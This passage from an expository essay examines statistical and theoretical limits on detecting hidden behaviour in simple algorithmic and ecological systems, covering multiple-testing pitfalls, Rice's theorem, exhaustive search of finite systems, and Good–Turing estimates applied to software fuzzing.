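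The improved fit confirms very little, because leaving out the points that fit a curve badly normally improves the fit to the rest. A better test would have been to predict the excess and then look for it in new settings. Even if the excess appeared again, someone would have to explain why the frequencies should follow an exponential curve. Otherwise, a departure from the curve may show only that it was the wrong curve.

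The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Besides recovery time, Samanta and colleagues measured how much each pulse changed the prey population's level afterwards. In 90.6% of the settings where both measures showed a trend, recovery became slower, which counts as sensitisation, while the change in level became smaller, which counts as habituation. Samanta and colleagues report both, but a researcher who picked one measure after seeing the results could have reported either kind of learning.

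### The missing list of failures

Readers can't correct for multiple testing unless they know how many things the researchers tried. Levin told Fridman that his group had looked at about five other systems, but didn't say how many properties it had tested in each. Suppose that none of the five had any hidden behaviour. If the group ran 20 independent tests on each system at the 5% level, there would be an 11% chance that every system showed at least one false positive. With 60 tests on each, the chance would be 79%.

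Levin is aware of the problem. He tells Fridman about anthrobots, small moving bodies that his group makes from human windpipe cells. When the researchers put them on a layer of neurons with a scratch through it, the anthrobots healed the scratch. He stresses that this was the first thing the group checked, not experiment number 972 out of a thousand. A first test needs no correction for later ones, so the order counts in the result's favour. But one success in one attempt is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Even if the researchers had chosen the property at random, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as few as one property in 20 showing anything.

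Some null results are in print, including those for delayed gratification in selection sort and for learning in three published ecological models. Samanta and colleagues also tested one population whose recovery time had jumped at the third pulse of one size, and found that it was no quicker to jump when the pulse size changed. These null results are few compared with the positive findings, and they come from studies that also had positive findings to report. A system that showed nothing at all would be less likely to lead to a paper.

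Levin's plan to map which systems have which abilities requires a record of such failures. He gives the example of a system that shows habituation, sensitisation and delayed gratification but not classical conditioning. A record of successes alone would not be enough, because a missing ability could mean either that the system had failed the test or that nobody had tried it.

### What theory rules out

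In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out a fully general program for detecting hidden behaviour in other programs' code. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

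The argument works by turning any such procedure into a solution to a problem that has none. Suppose that someone had a checker that could decide whether any given program sorts every list correctly. Take any program *P* and any input for it, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs *P* on that input and throws away the result.
2. It sorts whatever list the user has given it.

The new program sorts every list if *P* eventually stops, but never reaches the second step if *P* runs forever. We could therefore use the checker's result on the new program to determine whether *P* stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

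Rice's theorem does not directly cover clustering, because clustering happens while a program runs and leaves no trace in the sorted values. But the same construction works if the second step is a mixed sort whose cells are certain to cluster at some point. A universal detector of clustering would then reveal whether *P* stops. Questions with a time limit can be answered by running the program. For example, running it for a thousand steps from a given start shows whether cells cluster within those steps.

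The theorem still allows us to prove many things about particular programs, such as that every swap in bubble sort removes exactly one inversion. A detector can also be useful if it sometimes gives no answer.

Finite systems escape the theorem altogether. A deterministic system with a limited number of states must eventually stop or repeat itself, so an experimenter can in principle run it from every starting state and look. The cost is the problem, since 100 distinct numbers have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders. If each cell also has one of two algotypes, the cells take turns in a fixed order and a computer completes a million runs a second, a full check takes this long:

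| Cells | Starting rows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 1 hour |
| 12 | 2.0 × 10¹² | 23 days |
| 15 | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1,400 years |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 81 billion years |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷⁴ years |

Checking every possible row of ten cells is therefore easy, and it would replace statistical estimates of clustering with exact figures. But the results might not hold for longer rows. The block-expanding rules for density classification, for example, did much better than guessing on 149 cells but hardly better on 999. A complete check also measures only the behaviour that the experimenter chose to measure.

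### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

When a complete check is impossible, an experimenter can still estimate how much a set of runs has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to do this for software testing. If many of the species in a sample of rainforest insects appear only once, ecologists infer that they have probably missed many more.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good later published, turns this into a number:

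chance that the next run shows a new class ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of runs and *f*₁ is the number of classes of behaviour that appeared exactly once. If 12 classes appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new class is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 runs at random and treat it as the last. Its class would be new only if none of the other 999 runs belonged to it. This is true of exactly 12 runs, so the chance of picking one is 1.2%. One more run from the same source should be about as likely to show a new class.

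Böhme tried this on a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The software was a widely used library for reading images. Each class was a path through the library's code, together with whether the input made it crash:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
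| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

The estimates fit what happened in between. In the second 12 hours, the fuzzer found about 150 new paths in 61 million inputs, or 2.5 in a million. None of the inputs caused a crash. Since a first crash would have counted as a new class, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using it this way too. A researcher looking for hidden goals could do the same, provided that the behaviour would count as a new class.

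Estimating how many classes remain unseen is harder. A common formula estimates the total by adding *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already seen, where *f*₂ is the number of classes that appeared exactly twice. If four classes appeared twice in the 1,000 runs, the formula would give 144/8 = 18 unseen classes. In Böhme's example, the formula gave a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours, 5,200 after 24 hours and 5,408 after a week. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably much too high.

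Beer's complete map of the glider can be used to check an estimate of the chance of seeing a new response. Suppose an experimenter had tried only 1,000 random surroundings for the wedge, and 996 destroyed it, three made it reverse and one made it skip the rocket stage. Only one response appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next trial would produce a new response would be 0.1%. The response missing from this sample is that the wedge carries on undisturbed, which happens in 8,320 of the 16.8 million surroundings, so the true chance is 0.05%. The estimate would be about right, but the experimenter would still not know what the missing response was.

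### Classes that the descriptor merges

All these estimates depend on how the experimenter divides behaviour into classes. If the descriptor is the final order of a mixed sorting row, 1,000 runs with 100 different values all belong to one class. No class has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of seeing something new is zero, even though cells clustered in run after run. If the descriptor is the full list of swaps, each of the same 1,000 runs will almost certainly be unique, and the estimate is 100%.

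A useful descriptor lies somewhere between these extremes, but the formula can't identify it. If the runs were grouped by their highest level of clustering, in steps of five percentage points, the formula would give a sensible estimate of how often new levels of clustering would still appear, but it wouldn't show whether the fast cells tended to gather on the left.

The estimate also applies only to the conditions that the experimenter sampled. A thousand undisturbed runs don't show how a system responds to obstacles, and Böhme limits every claim to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The formula assumes that earlier results don't influence which run comes next, but the fuzzer builds new inputs from those that led to new paths. Nearly six hours into the test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 when the fuzzer suddenly found many more. Böhme found that the bias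 from reusing inputs faded as discoveries became rare. Curiosity searches use their earlier results even more directly, so it is safer to apply the formula to the random sampling that researchers usually run alongside them for comparison.

The same arithmetic could be applied to the researchers' own reports. Suppose several teams studied one system independently and made a total of 20 reports of regularities, and eight regularities were reported only once. The chance that the next report would describe something new would be about 8/20, or 40%. But if all the teams worked from the same handbook, they would mostly repeat one another's findings, and the estimate would be low even if they had all missed a lot.
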